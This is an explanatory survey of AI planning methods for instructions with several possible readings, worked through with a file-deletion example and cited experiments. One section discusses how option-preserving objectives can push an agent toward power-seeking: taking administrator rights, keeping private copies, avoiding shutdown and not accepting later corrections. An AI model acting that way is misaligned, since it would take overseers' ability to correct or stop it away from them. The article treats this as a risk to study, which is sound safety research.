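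One reply is to drop very improbable readings before looking for the worst one, as the chance constraint does. This works here, but it leaves the user unprotected if one of the dropped readings is correct, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. Another reply is that an agent should minimise expected cost when it has trustworthy probabilities and use minimax regret only when it has none. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) objects to averaging because maximising expected reward is the same as planning for the average reward function, which ignores how uncertain the agent is. That objection is weaker when the readings already include the serious losses, as they did with the project files, where averaging made the agent careful because one of the numbers in the average was 100.

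The objection is stronger when nobody has anticipated the loss. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot on maps with grass, dirt and a target, and forgets that other maps may contain lava. The robot works out which reward functions would have led to the same behaviour on the designer's maps. Some of these penalise lava and some reward it, so planning for the worst of them keeps the robot away from lava. The paper acknowledges that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggests that the robot should ask the designer about such things.

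The agent can assume the worst-case reward function for a whole route or separately for each step. If it does so for each step, the assumed reward function can change along the way, which is why Regan and Boutilier reject this approach for regret. *Inverse Reward Design* nevertheless found it more reliable for avoiding lava. Its robot considers only a sample of reward functions, and choosing separately at each step allows different members of the sample to be the worst case for different kinds of terrain.

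### Comparing costs across readings

Every rule that uses costs assumes that 10 units of loss under one reading are comparable to 10 units under another. The worst-case rule also depends on where each scale's zero is set. *Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with two actions. If a designer shifts the scales so that one action scores zero under every reward function, the worst-case rule picks that action unless the other is better under all of them.

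The rule therefore needs a sensible reference point, and the paper tries three:

- With the starting situation as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the possible reward functions disagree strongly.
- With the average behaviour on the designer's maps as zero, it tends to repeat what would have worked there.
- The third option adjusts for how much reward is available in total under each reward function.

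The second worked best in the lava tests, probably because the new maps were so similar to the old ones. A plan's regret under a reading is its cost minus the cost of the best plan under that reading, so adding a constant to every plan's cost under one reading doesn't change any plan's regret.

Multiplying the costs under one reading does change the result. If every cost under R3 were ten times as high, the regret of "archive, delete" under R3 would be 110, and "delete" would become the best plan by both minimax regret and expected regret.

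A designer could rescale regret under each reading so that the best plan scores 0 and the worst scores 1. This would treat the loss of irreplaceable files as no worse than a task left undone. With the original costs, "delete" would then have an expected regret of 0.20 and "archive, delete" would have 0.24, so the agent would delete the only copy. The scale would also depend on which plans were listed, since adding a terrible plan shrinks the rescaled differences between the others.

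Comparing losses across readings is easier than comparing losses between different people, because all the readings are guesses about what one user wants. That user could in principle say whether a lost file is worse than a leftover copy, or express both losses in hours of work. An agent that cannot ask has to rely on somebody's estimate, but it can at least check whether its choice would change if the estimate were off by a factor of two or ten.

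### Leaving some plans unranked

Some goals may not be comparable on a common scale. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people should not use an objective that ranks every outcome. He bases this on impossibility theorems in ethics, which show that certain intuitions about what makes a population better off cannot all hold in one complete ranking. He proposes uncertain objectives instead, which can be either partial orders, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or probability distributions over complete rankings.

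Randomizing can divide the risk of failure among the requirements, but it does not remove such a conflict. If no ranking satisfies all *n* requirements, every ranking breaks at least one, so the probabilities of breaking each requirement add up to at least 1, and at least one requirement is broken with probability 1/*n* or more. By the same reasoning, no other random choice of plan can do better under both R2 and R3 than a coin toss between them.

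For an ambiguous instruction, the natural partial order ranks one plan above another only if the first is at least as good under every reading and better under at least one. "Archive, delete" beats doing nothing under all three readings, so the agent can rule out inaction. The order does not rank "delete", "unpublish" and "archive, delete" against each other, because in any pair, each plan has lower regret under at least one reading. The advantage of a partial order is that rescaling regret under any reading would not change these comparisons.

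The partial order leaves three plans, but the agent can carry out only one. If it has to choose one itself, it needs one of the earlier rules to break the tie, so it must again compare scales across readings. A partial order is more useful when the agent can let the user choose among the remaining plans.

### Offering several plans

A small set of plans can cover several readings when no single plan covers them all. For each of R1, R2 and R3, either "delete" or "unpublish" is a best plan, and a user who comes back an hour later can pick one.

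Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, study how to choose such a set. If the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences, they suggest making the plans as different as possible. One measure of the distance between two plans compares their sets of actions *A* and *B*:

distance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Other versions compare the states that the plans pass through, or the ways in which one action makes another possible. If the planner has probabilities for what the user might want, it can instead minimise the expected cost of the plan that the user would pick. For a set *P* and a list of readings, this is

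Σₖ *p*ₖ · min over π in *P* of *c*ₖ(π).

The two measures give different advice about the project files:

| Pair offered | Distance | Expected cost of the user's pick |
|---|---|---|
| "delete" or "unpublish" | 1 | 1.0 |
| "archive, delete" or "unpublish" | 1 | 5.8 |
| "delete" or "archive, delete" | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Ranking the pairs of plans by distance ties the best pair with the worst and puts the second-best last. "Archive, delete" and "unpublish" share no actions, but neither suits a user who meant R3.

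A planner can leave out many plans because no user would rank them first. One example in the paper has seven plans that differ in duration and cost. For two of them, some other plan is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Of the remaining five, only three are best for some weighting of time against money, so a planner that offers those three includes a best plan for every such weighting.

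Nguyen and colleagues compared a planner that used probabilities for the weighting with one that only looked for different plans. In tests on 60 transport and logistics problems, with up to ten plans per set, the first planner produced the better set on 56. Sets were scored by expected cost, which the first planner was built to minimise, so the result shows that the method works as intended. No users took part, so the tests did not show whether people choose well from such sets. The researchers kept the sets small partly because they doubted that a user could inspect a large one.

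More recent work lets a designer specify which differences matter. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) introduces a toolkit that sorts plans by features chosen in advance and can explain why two plans count as different. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) uses it, among other things, to generate distinct story plots by maximising the number of different behaviours in a set of plans. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the approach to problems described by a simulator, where an earlier method sometimes returned plans that did the same thing with different actions. For the project files, the features could be whether a copy survives and whether the drive is free. "Delete" and "delete, shred" would then count as one option, because both free the drive and leave no copy.

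## Acting before the objective is known

A user who has left for the day usually comes back, so the agent can often expect an answer later. Until then, it can take actions that are useful immediately and keep its options open for the rest of the task, without committing to a complete plan.

### A start that suits every reading

A prefix is the sequence of actions an agent takes before it learns which reading is right. The prefix is option-preserving if the agent can still satisfy any reading in the candidate set afterwards. If the prefix leads from state *s* to state *t*, this means there is a classical plan from *t* to *G*ₖ for every reading *k*.

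The project files can be in six states. The table shows how many more actions the agent would need from each state after learning which reading of the objective is correct.

| Where the files are | R1, free the drive | R2, end outside access but keep a copy | R3, destroy every copy | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive, open to outsiders (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| drive, closed to outsiders | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
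| drive and archive, open | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| drive and archive, closed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| archive only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| nowhere | 0 | impossible | 0 | none | none |

"Unpublish" leads to the second row and "archive, delete" to the fifth, so both are option-preserving. "Delete" alone leads to the last row, a dead end for R2.

To check a prefix, a program solves one classical planning problem for each reading of the objective, starting from the prefix's final state. If actions have predictable outcomes, the program can skip the earlier states, because an agent in any of them could finish the prefix and then reach any goal reachable from the final state. So if the check succeeds for every reading, the user can say which reading is correct at any point during the prefix.

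An option-preserving prefix can be irreversible. In this example, no action restores outsiders' access after "unpublish", but "unpublish" still qualifies because none of the three readings requires that access.

Doing nothing also passes the test whenever each reading of the objective is achievable at the start. The test rules out harmful prefixes, but the agent needs another way to choose among the rest.

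### Choosing where to wait

One option is to move to a state that is close to all the candidate goals. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, define a planning centroid as a reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost to the goals,

(1/*n*) Σₖ *w*ₖ *h*\*(*s*, *G*ₖ),

where *n* is the number of goals, *w*ₖ is the weight of goal *k* and *h*\*(*s*, *G*ₖ) is the cost of the cheapest plan from *s* to that goal. A minimum covering state is one with the lowest worst-case cost instead.

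The two can be far apart. Suppose a delivery robot waits in a corridor of seven rooms, and the next call will come from room 1, 2 or 7:

**1** — **2** — 3 — 4 — 5 — 6 — **7**

| Waiting room | Steps to rooms 1, 2 and 7 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 6 | 2.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 5 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 7 | 6, 5, 0 | 3.67 | 6 |

With equal weights, room 2 is the centroid and room 4 is the minimum covering state. If 60 per cent of the calls came from room 7 and 20 per cent from each of the other two, the centroid would move to room 7.

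Pozanco and colleagues use centroids in contests between opponents. In their example, the police do not know whether a fleeing suspect is heading for a bus, a train or a plane. If a patrol waits to find out, it may be too far away to stop the suspect, so it starts driving towards a central position first. A helper can do the same to be ready sooner.

Both kinds of waiting state automatically keep every goal reachable, as long as at least one state the agent can reach does so and every goal has a positive weight. If the agent can't reach a goal from some state, that goal has infinite cost, which makes both the average and the worst-case cost from that state infinite.

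For the project files, the centroid is the state with a copy only in the archive. The worst-case measure is the same for that state, the starting state and the state that "unpublish" produces, because each is at most one action from any goal.

Neither measure counts the actions needed to reach the waiting state. The agent takes two actions to archive and delete, then needs 0.33 more on average, for a total of 2.33. An agent that waits needs only one action after the answer. Moving to the centroid is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise be idle, or if the user benefits in the meantime, for example because strangers can no longer open the files.

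### When the answer could come at any time

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) includes these interim benefits in a model called a delayed specification assistance game. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant both want to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

In the delayed version, the assistant sees the state of the world and has a probability for each possible reward function. At a random time *t*, the human fully reveals the true one. The assistant cannot influence when this happens and gets no hints beforehand. Turner and colleagues compare the situation to a driver with no passenger, who can wait where many likely customers are easy to reach.

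After the answer, the assistant should follow the best policy for the reward function it now knows, so only its behaviour before the answer is in question. Turner and colleagues prove that the value of a prefix policy is

(1 − γ) E[ Σ γⁱ *R̄*(*s*ᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(*s*ₜ) ],

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *t*. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and *R̄* is the average of the possible reward functions. POWER(*s*) measures how well an agent starting from *s* could do, on average over those functions, if it knew which one was right. It leaves out the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect.

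The formula describes a trade-off between reward now and the ability to pursue later objectives. If the answer is extremely far off, the agent does best by maximising the average reward. If the average reward is the same everywhere, only that ability matters.

The problem becomes much easier if the answer has the same probability *p* of arriving at every step. The agent can then treat the wait as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

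*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) E[*R*(*s*)] + *p* E[*V*\*ᵣ(*s*)]

and the discount factor (1 − *p*)γ. Here *V*\*ᵣ(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for *R* collects from *s*. This reward is stationary, meaning that it does not depend on how long the agent has waited.

To apply this to the project files, suppose the agent earns 1 per step while the files meet the user's reading, and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and let R1, R2 and R3 have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

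| State | E[*R*] | E[*V*\*] | *R*′ if *p* = 0.05 | *R*′ if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive, open (start) | 0 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 2.70 |
| drive, closed | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| archive only | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1.05 | 3.30 |
| nowhere | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.16 | 2.96 |

With *p* = 0.3, the answer takes about three steps on average, and the best prefix is "archive, delete". With *p* = 0.05, it takes 20 steps, and the best prefix is "delete".

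So an agent can solve this game perfectly and still destroy the only copy. Deleting satisfies two probable readings at once, and when the wait is long, doing so is worth more than the chance to satisfy R2 later. A designer who wants every reading to stay reachable has to add that as a separate requirement, or penalize the loss of wanted files more than an unfinished task.

### Two gridworld tests

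Turner and colleagues used their game to grade an earlier method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP gives the agent a main reward and subtracts a penalty for changing its ability to pursue other objectives:

*R*ᴬᵁᴾ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could collect under auxiliary objective *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then acted as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *n* is the number of auxiliary objectives. The tests used 20 auxiliary objectives, all generated at random, so they contained no information about what the designer wanted.

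The tests used two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target can push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In the other, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. An AUP agent and an ordinary agent each acted for ten steps. Turner and colleagues then scored how well each could do if it learned a new objective at that point. The table shows AUP's score minus the ordinary agent's.

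| Objective revealed | Crate world | Pacing-person world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives: AUP ahead | 78% of the time | 49% of the time |
| 1,000 random objectives: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random objectives: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| reach the target without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| the exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages in the fourth row are unsurprising, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed AUP to pass these tests. The last row is more informative because it shows that the AUP agent gave up very little even when the revealed objective was the reverse of the intended one.

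For random objectives, AUP helped in the crate world but did no better than chance in the other world, and Turner and colleagues do not know why. They have shown that AUP's formula resembles a solution to their game but have not proved that AUP solves it.

### Acting on expected cost

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant built to help a person working on the same task. In one of its test worlds, a person wants one of four gems, and a robot helps by fetching single-use keys and unlocking doors.

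CLIPS estimates the probability of each goal from what the person has done and said. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost,

Σ *p*(*g*) *Q*(*s*, *a*; *g*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*; *g*) estimates the cost of reaching goal *g* if the robot takes action *a* now and the two cooperate afterwards.

In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the most likely gem, the blue one, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems, and CLIPS opened it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a method that picks one goal at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for that goal. That method opened Door 2 on average 66 per cent of the time.

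The difference also appeared across two whole test sets, one with 30 gem problems and one with 25 household tasks. Precision here is the share of the robot's chosen actions that were right.

| Method | Precision, gems | Plan length, gems | Precision, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest expected cost | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| one sampled goal | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

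Sampling did better than the expected-cost rule in the one gem problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal for the person. The rule made the robot take the wrong action every time, whereas random sampling sometimes produced the right one.

Minimizing expected cost discourages a robot from making a goal unreachable only if that goal has some weight in the calculation. CLIPS dropped any hypothesis with a weight below 0.02 to save time, so the robot could make an improbable goal unreachable without increasing the expected cost it calculated.

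The rule is also short-sighted, because it scores each action as if the agent will learn the goal immediately afterwards. In the project files example, with the same probabilities as before, an agent that minimises the expected number of steps left will first unpublish, which reduces this number from 1 to 0.8. It then gets stuck, because archiving next would raise the number to 1.2, even though deleting after that would lower it to 0.4. An agent that expects to learn the goal immediately also has no reason to ask a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over belief states to deal with such problems.

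### When one step is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which the assumption is exactly right because a single human action reveals the goal.

In one example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and only the person knows which of two shapes is the target. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

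Suppose that the person places a block at the side, and that the robot assumes people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants both blocks at the side would always make this move, while someone who wants the other shape would make it half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial probability for the first shape, the updated probability is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

This stays below one half when *b* is less than a third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not help the person either, because the robot would take that as proof of the second shape. The person therefore has no move that leads to the right result.

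The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person anticipates its reaction. Someone who wants a block on top does slightly better by starting there, because this leaves the robot in no doubt. If the person starts at the side instead, the robot can conclude that they want both blocks at the side, whatever it believed before.

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if this kind of reasoning gives every goal its own identifying actions and the human loses nothing by taking them. They prove that one round of the reasoning is then enough for an optimal joint strategy, because the human and the robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

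The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational human who follows the same convention as the robot. The evidence consists of calculations for the two block shapes. Lazarski and Fisac leave for later work the cases where an action only narrows down the goals.

The project files case does not meet the conditions while the user is away, because the user does nothing that could show which reading of the objective is correct. Even for a user at the keyboard, answering a question takes extra effort, whereas the person with the blocks had to place one anyway.

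### Keeping goals reachable for other people

An agent may know its own goal and still be unsure what people will want next. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, look for classical plans that reach a given goal while doing as little damage as possible to later ones. They define three objectives:

- A fluent-preserving plan changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal. ("Fluent" is a planner's word for a fact that can change.)
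- A goal-preserving plan makes as few later goals as possible unreachable for the agents who might pursue them.
- A policy-preserving plan spoils as few existing plans as possible, so that other agents do not have to replan.

Each later goal can have a weight, such as the probability that somebody will pursue it next. With these probabilities as weights, a goal-preserving plan has the best chance of leaving the next goal reachable. The agent can also include its own possible goals. If these are the possible readings of an instruction, a plan that makes none of them unreachable is option-preserving.

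The three objectives can conflict. Suppose the agent has to free the drive, as in R1, but somebody may later want R2 or R3. Before the agent acts, the plan for R2 is "unpublish" and the plan for R3 is "delete".

| Plan | Extra facts changed | Later goals lost | Existing plans spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 1: outside access | 1: R2 | 1: "unpublish" for R2 |
| archive, delete | 2: outside access, archive copy | 0 | 1: "delete" for R3 |

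Counting changed facts favours "delete", because making a backup also changes a fact. Counting spoiled plans gives a tie, since "delete" no longer achieves R3 once the archive holds a copy. Only the count of lost goals favours "archive, delete".

#### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues find such plans by rewriting the problem so that a standard cost-minimising planner can solve it. For goal-preserving plans, the rewritten problem works like this:

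1. The planner first finds actions that reach the original goal. These actions cost nothing.
2. A special action saves a copy of the resulting state.
3. For each later goal, the planner can simulate the relevant agent's actions. If they reach the goal, the planner ticks it off for free. Otherwise it has to mark the goal as lost and pay that goal's weight.
4. The planner restores the saved state before it tries the next goal.
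5. The rewritten problem is complete when every later goal has a tick or a mark.

The optimal solution therefore minimizes the total weight of later goals lost. The agent carries out only the actions from step 1, and the rest are bookkeeping. Because the step 1 actions carry no penalty, the real plan may be longer than necessary.

The main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks access to all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares on the way, and if it chooses them well, it blocks access to only one goal.

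The researchers tested 12 problems, most of them adapted from standard planning benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Later goals | Lost, ordinary plan | Lost, fluent-preserving | Lost, goal-preserving | Planning time, ordinary and goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s, 38.0 s |
| floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s, 56.4 s |
| floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 s, 97.2 s |
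| storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s, 16.2 s |

Goal-preserving plans never lost more goals than ordinary plans, but in seven of the 12 problems the ordinary plan lost none. On floortile-a, the plan that changed the fewest facts lost a goal that the ordinary plan left reachable, just as "delete" does in the file example.

The method is slow for such small problems. The rewriting also takes time. It went from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds when the researchers tripled the number of objects in storage-c by adding irrelevant ones. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, therefore calls for more efficient algorithms.

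The method also considers only the next goal somebody pursues and assumes that other agents wait until the plan is finished. It cannot protect anything missing from the model's facts.

### Can keeping options open lead to a grab for power?

An agent can be ready for almost any instruction if it controls many resources and nobody can switch it off. For example, an assistant that expects unpredictable requests about files would benefit from administrator rights and private copies of all the files. It would also benefit from staying on overnight, because if it is off in the morning, it cannot carry out a request under any interpretation.

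*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent's options open and avoid deactivation. An agent in the delayed specification game has a more direct incentive to do this, since POWER is one of the two terms it maximises. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent may not be a good idea in a shared environment, because it might prevent people from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach easily.

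The objection matters little for an agent with only the five file actions, because none of them gives it new resources or affects its off switch. It matters more for agents with broad permissions.

An agent in this game arguably has a reason to let the user answer, because maximising an average of all the readings is usually worse than knowing the right one. But the model includes only one answer, which is complete and correct and which the agent cannot block. The agent then pursues the objective it has learned, and has no reason to accept a second correction if the user made a mistake.

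Another approach is to preserve other agents' options as well as the agent's own. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, which it can reach but shorter agents cannot. If a designer listed "the user withdraws the agent's access" among the goals to preserve, the planner would penalize a plan that locked the user out.

This works only for goals on the list. Klassen and colleagues concede that a robot might cause more disruption elsewhere to protect the listed goals. They also point out that somebody could use the same techniques to restrict other agents on purpose.

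AUP addresses the objection by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each change, an agent that acquired administrator rights would be penalised for the extra ability they gave it. But the gridworld tests provide no evidence that taking the absolute value makes a difference. Turner and colleagues tried a version without it, which penalises average gains and rewards average losses, and it behaved identically in both worlds.

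Penalising gains also discourages useful preparation. Suppose the agent has archived the project files and is about to delete them from the drive. The deletion brings it one action closer to the goal under R1, R2 and R3. If these were its auxiliary objectives, AUP would penalise the agent for all three improvements. A designer therefore has to choose how much readiness to give up to reduce the risk that the agent accumulates power.

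Turner writes that the dissertation offers no approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power. Turner and colleagues add that having a formula for the right trade-off is different from knowing how to train an AI system to follow it. Getting the system to follow the formula is less difficult with a symbolic planner, which searches for plans using the objective its designer wrote down, but the difficulty remains for agents whose behaviour comes from training, including those built on language models.

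## Which readings belong in the set

All the guarantees so far assume that the candidate set includes the user's true objective and that the planner's model has the facts needed to state it. If the true objective is missing from the set, a plan can preserve every candidate reading and still ruin the objective. Satisfying every candidate does not prevent this, nor does asking the user to choose among them.

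### Goals that never reach the list

Someone who builds a planning model by hand usually writes the goal at the same time, so the goal tends to mention whatever matters in the model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that users may leave more out when a program has learned the model from data, because they may not know which facts it contains. The paper gives six reasons for incomplete goals, and three of them are easy to see in the project files:

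- **The user does not know about a side effect.** In the paper's example, a robot breaks a vase because the person who set its goal never thought about what stood in the way. Similarly, a client's web page might link to the project folder, so that "unpublish" breaks the page.
- **The user does not know that the model contains a fact.** Suppose the model records whether an archive copy is encrypted. A user who would want encryption may not realise that the planner can take it into account.
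- **The model cannot express the effect.** Suppose archiving a file erases its edit history. The model has only three facts, and none of them concerns edit history.

The third problem, a goal the model cannot express, is the hardest to fix. The project files have six possible states, so a planner can distinguish only 63 goals, one for each non-empty set of states. "Keep a copy with its edit history" is not among them. The closest goal is "keep a copy", and "archive, delete" meets that goal while destroying the history. Even if the user mentions the history, the planner cannot use that information until somebody adds a fact about it to the model.

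The other three reasons are that a user may misunderstand what a fact refers to (such as how small an object must be to count as "small"), may trust a model that wrongly treats a side effect as impossible, or may expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense. The paper offers no data on how often any of this happens. It also notes that learned models may have the advantage of large vocabularies, which would let a planner detect side effects the user never mentioned.

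### Working back from mistaken beliefs

When people state a goal, they leave out what they take for granted, which depends on how they think the agent works. *Goal Alignment* uses those beliefs to recover the missing part of the goal. In its example, someone asks a household robot to make tea by fetching a ladder, climbing up to the good tea leaves and using those. The robot cannot climb ladders, but the plan still shows that the user wanted tea made from the good leaves. Without the plan, the robot would have used poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard.

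Let *G*ᴴ be the stated goal and *G*\* the true one. The stated goal is misaligned if some action sequence achieves *G*ᴴ in the robot's model without achieving *G*\*. The robot has a copy of the user's beliefs about it, and it simulates the user's plan under those beliefs. If the simulation ends in state *S*ᴴ, the method assumes that

*G*ᴴ ⊆ *G*\* ⊆ *S*ᴴ.

The candidate set therefore contains the stated goal combined with any selection of the other facts in *S*ᴴ. With *n* other facts, there are 2ⁿ readings. If the stated goal is achievable, the robot proceeds as follows:

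1. It checks whether it can achieve all of *S*ᴴ. If so, it does that and asks nothing.
2. Otherwise, it asks whether the user cares about one of the other facts.
3. If the user does, it adds the fact to the goal. It gives up if it can no longer achieve the goal.
4. If the user does not, it drops the fact. It stops asking if it can achieve everything that remains.

The first step works because *S*ᴴ contains every fact in every reading, so a plan that achieves it satisfies them all.

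The robot asks first about facts whose answers seem most likely to settle whether the task is possible. To do this, it needs the probability that the user wants a fact *f*, which it takes to be proportional to

exp(−β |*C*(π) − *C*(π*f*)|).

Here *C*(π) is the cost of the user's plan, *C*(π*f*) is the lowest cost of any plan for the stated goal plus *f* under the user's beliefs, and β sets how rational the robot assumes the user is. Fetching a ladder would be wasted effort if any tea would do, so the goal probably includes good leaves.

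Suppose a user asks the agent to clear the project files off the drive, wrongly believing that deleted files go to the archive automatically. The user's plan is "delete", which the user expects to leave an archive copy and end outside access. That gives four readings, because the user may or may not care about each outcome. The plan "archive, delete" satisfies all four, so the agent doesn't need to ask a question.

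The researchers tested the method with a simulated user on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact at random from each goal and made the user's beliefs partly wrong.

| Problems (five each) | Facts the robot could ask about | Solved without a question | Mean questions on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| stacking blocks | 3 to 8 | 0 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| driving deliveries | 21 to 26 | 4 | 14.1 |
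| elevators | 24 to 25 | 3 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| logistics | 12 to 13 | 2 | 9.8 to 10.8 |
| planetary rovers | 42 to 69 | 4 | 29.3 |

Most of the saving came from the first step. One rover problem had 69 undecided facts, or about 6 × 10²⁰ readings, and a single plan satisfied every reading. When the first step failed, the robot asked about more than half of the facts in 11 of 12 problems, and few people would tolerate 29 questions.

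The method also assumes that the stated goal may be incomplete but is not wrong. Suppose the user meant R2 (end outside access but keep a copy), but the agent takes "get rid of" to mean that the drive must hold no copy. If the archive is full and the user confirms that a copy must survive, the method finds no plan, although "unpublish" would have been enough.

### Comparing results with expectations

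*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends this approach to agents that maximise a reward function. In its simplest example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has them the wrong way round. Any reward function that looks right to the user makes the agent press the unsafe switch, so a search for the user's "true" reward function cannot succeed here. But the user's expectation that the agent will end up safe is the same whether the switches work as the user believes or as they actually do.

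An expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as "=" or ">", and a number. Together they constrain how often the agent visits those states, with later visits counting for less. For example, "= 0" means that the agent must never enter the set, and "> 0" means that it must reach the set. The user considers a reward function sufficient if, given what they believe about the world, every policy they think the agent might choose would meet all their expectations. Such a reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real world breaks at least one expectation.

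The agent does not know the expectations, but it can narrow them down by working out which policies would be optimal if the user's beliefs were true. A state that none of these policies visits may be forbidden, and a state that all of them visit may be required. The agent then looks for a policy in the real world that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that prevent it from doing so and tries again.

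The tests used small grid worlds, with a simulated user who had a slightly wrong map. The table shows the largest grid of each kind. The last column is for a simplified version of inverse reward design, which never asks questions.

| Grid | Questions | Time | Expectations broken without questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| movable walkway, 11 by 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| obstacles, 11 by 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
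| four rooms, 12 by 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| puddles, 11 by 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| maze, 9 by 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

The new method broke no expectations. Its design guarantees this as long as the user answers correctly and the agent knows exactly what the user believes. The comparison also favors the new method because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the inference step that defines the original inverse reward design. A second baseline, the minimax-regret method for asking about side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

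Both approaches require someone to obtain an accurate account of the user's beliefs. They also assume that the user and the agent describe the world with corresponding states or facts, so neither could recover a wish about edit history from a model that omits that history.

### Sets that contain the right reading at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction takes a model that assigns probabilities to readings and uses past cases to decide how many readings to keep. The probabilities may be badly wrong, and the method does not model the user's beliefs.

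Suppose a designer has *D* past instructions and knows the right reading of each. The score of a case is

*r* = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the right reading).

If the past cases and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all *D* + 1 scores. Let *q* be the *k*th smallest of the *D* past scores. The new score is then at most *q* with probability at least *k*/(*D* + 1). To get the right reading with probability at least 1 − α, the designer sets

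*k* = ⌈(*D* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and keeps every reading whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. The right reading is in this set exactly when its score is at most *q*. ∎

For example, with 99 past instructions and a target of 90 per cent, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the agent keeps readings with a probability of at least 0.25. If R1, R2 and R3 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it keeps R1 and R2, and "archive, delete" satisfies both. Plans chosen this way are acceptable for at least 90 per cent of instructions like these, if the agent can always find a plan that satisfies every reading it keeps. A chance constraint gives a similar guarantee, but only if the model's probabilities are correct.

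#### Asking when the set implies different actions

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, use a related method to decide when a robot should ask for help. In one task, the robot has to put a carrot in the right bin, but the user could be sorting by type or by colour. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the vegetable bin, 0.37 to the bin of orange things and 0.08 to the toy bin. With the threshold at 0.38 and the model's confidence rescaled, two bins remain, so the robot asks. If two possible intentions call for the same bin, the robot adds their probabilities and does not ask which one the user meant.

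RCIP lets the user limit both how often the robot leaves out the right action and how often it asks. It uses 400 past cases to test many thresholds and several ways of rescaling the model's confidence. It accepts a setting only if a statistical test rules out rates above the limits. The accepted settings respect the limits with a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of past cases.

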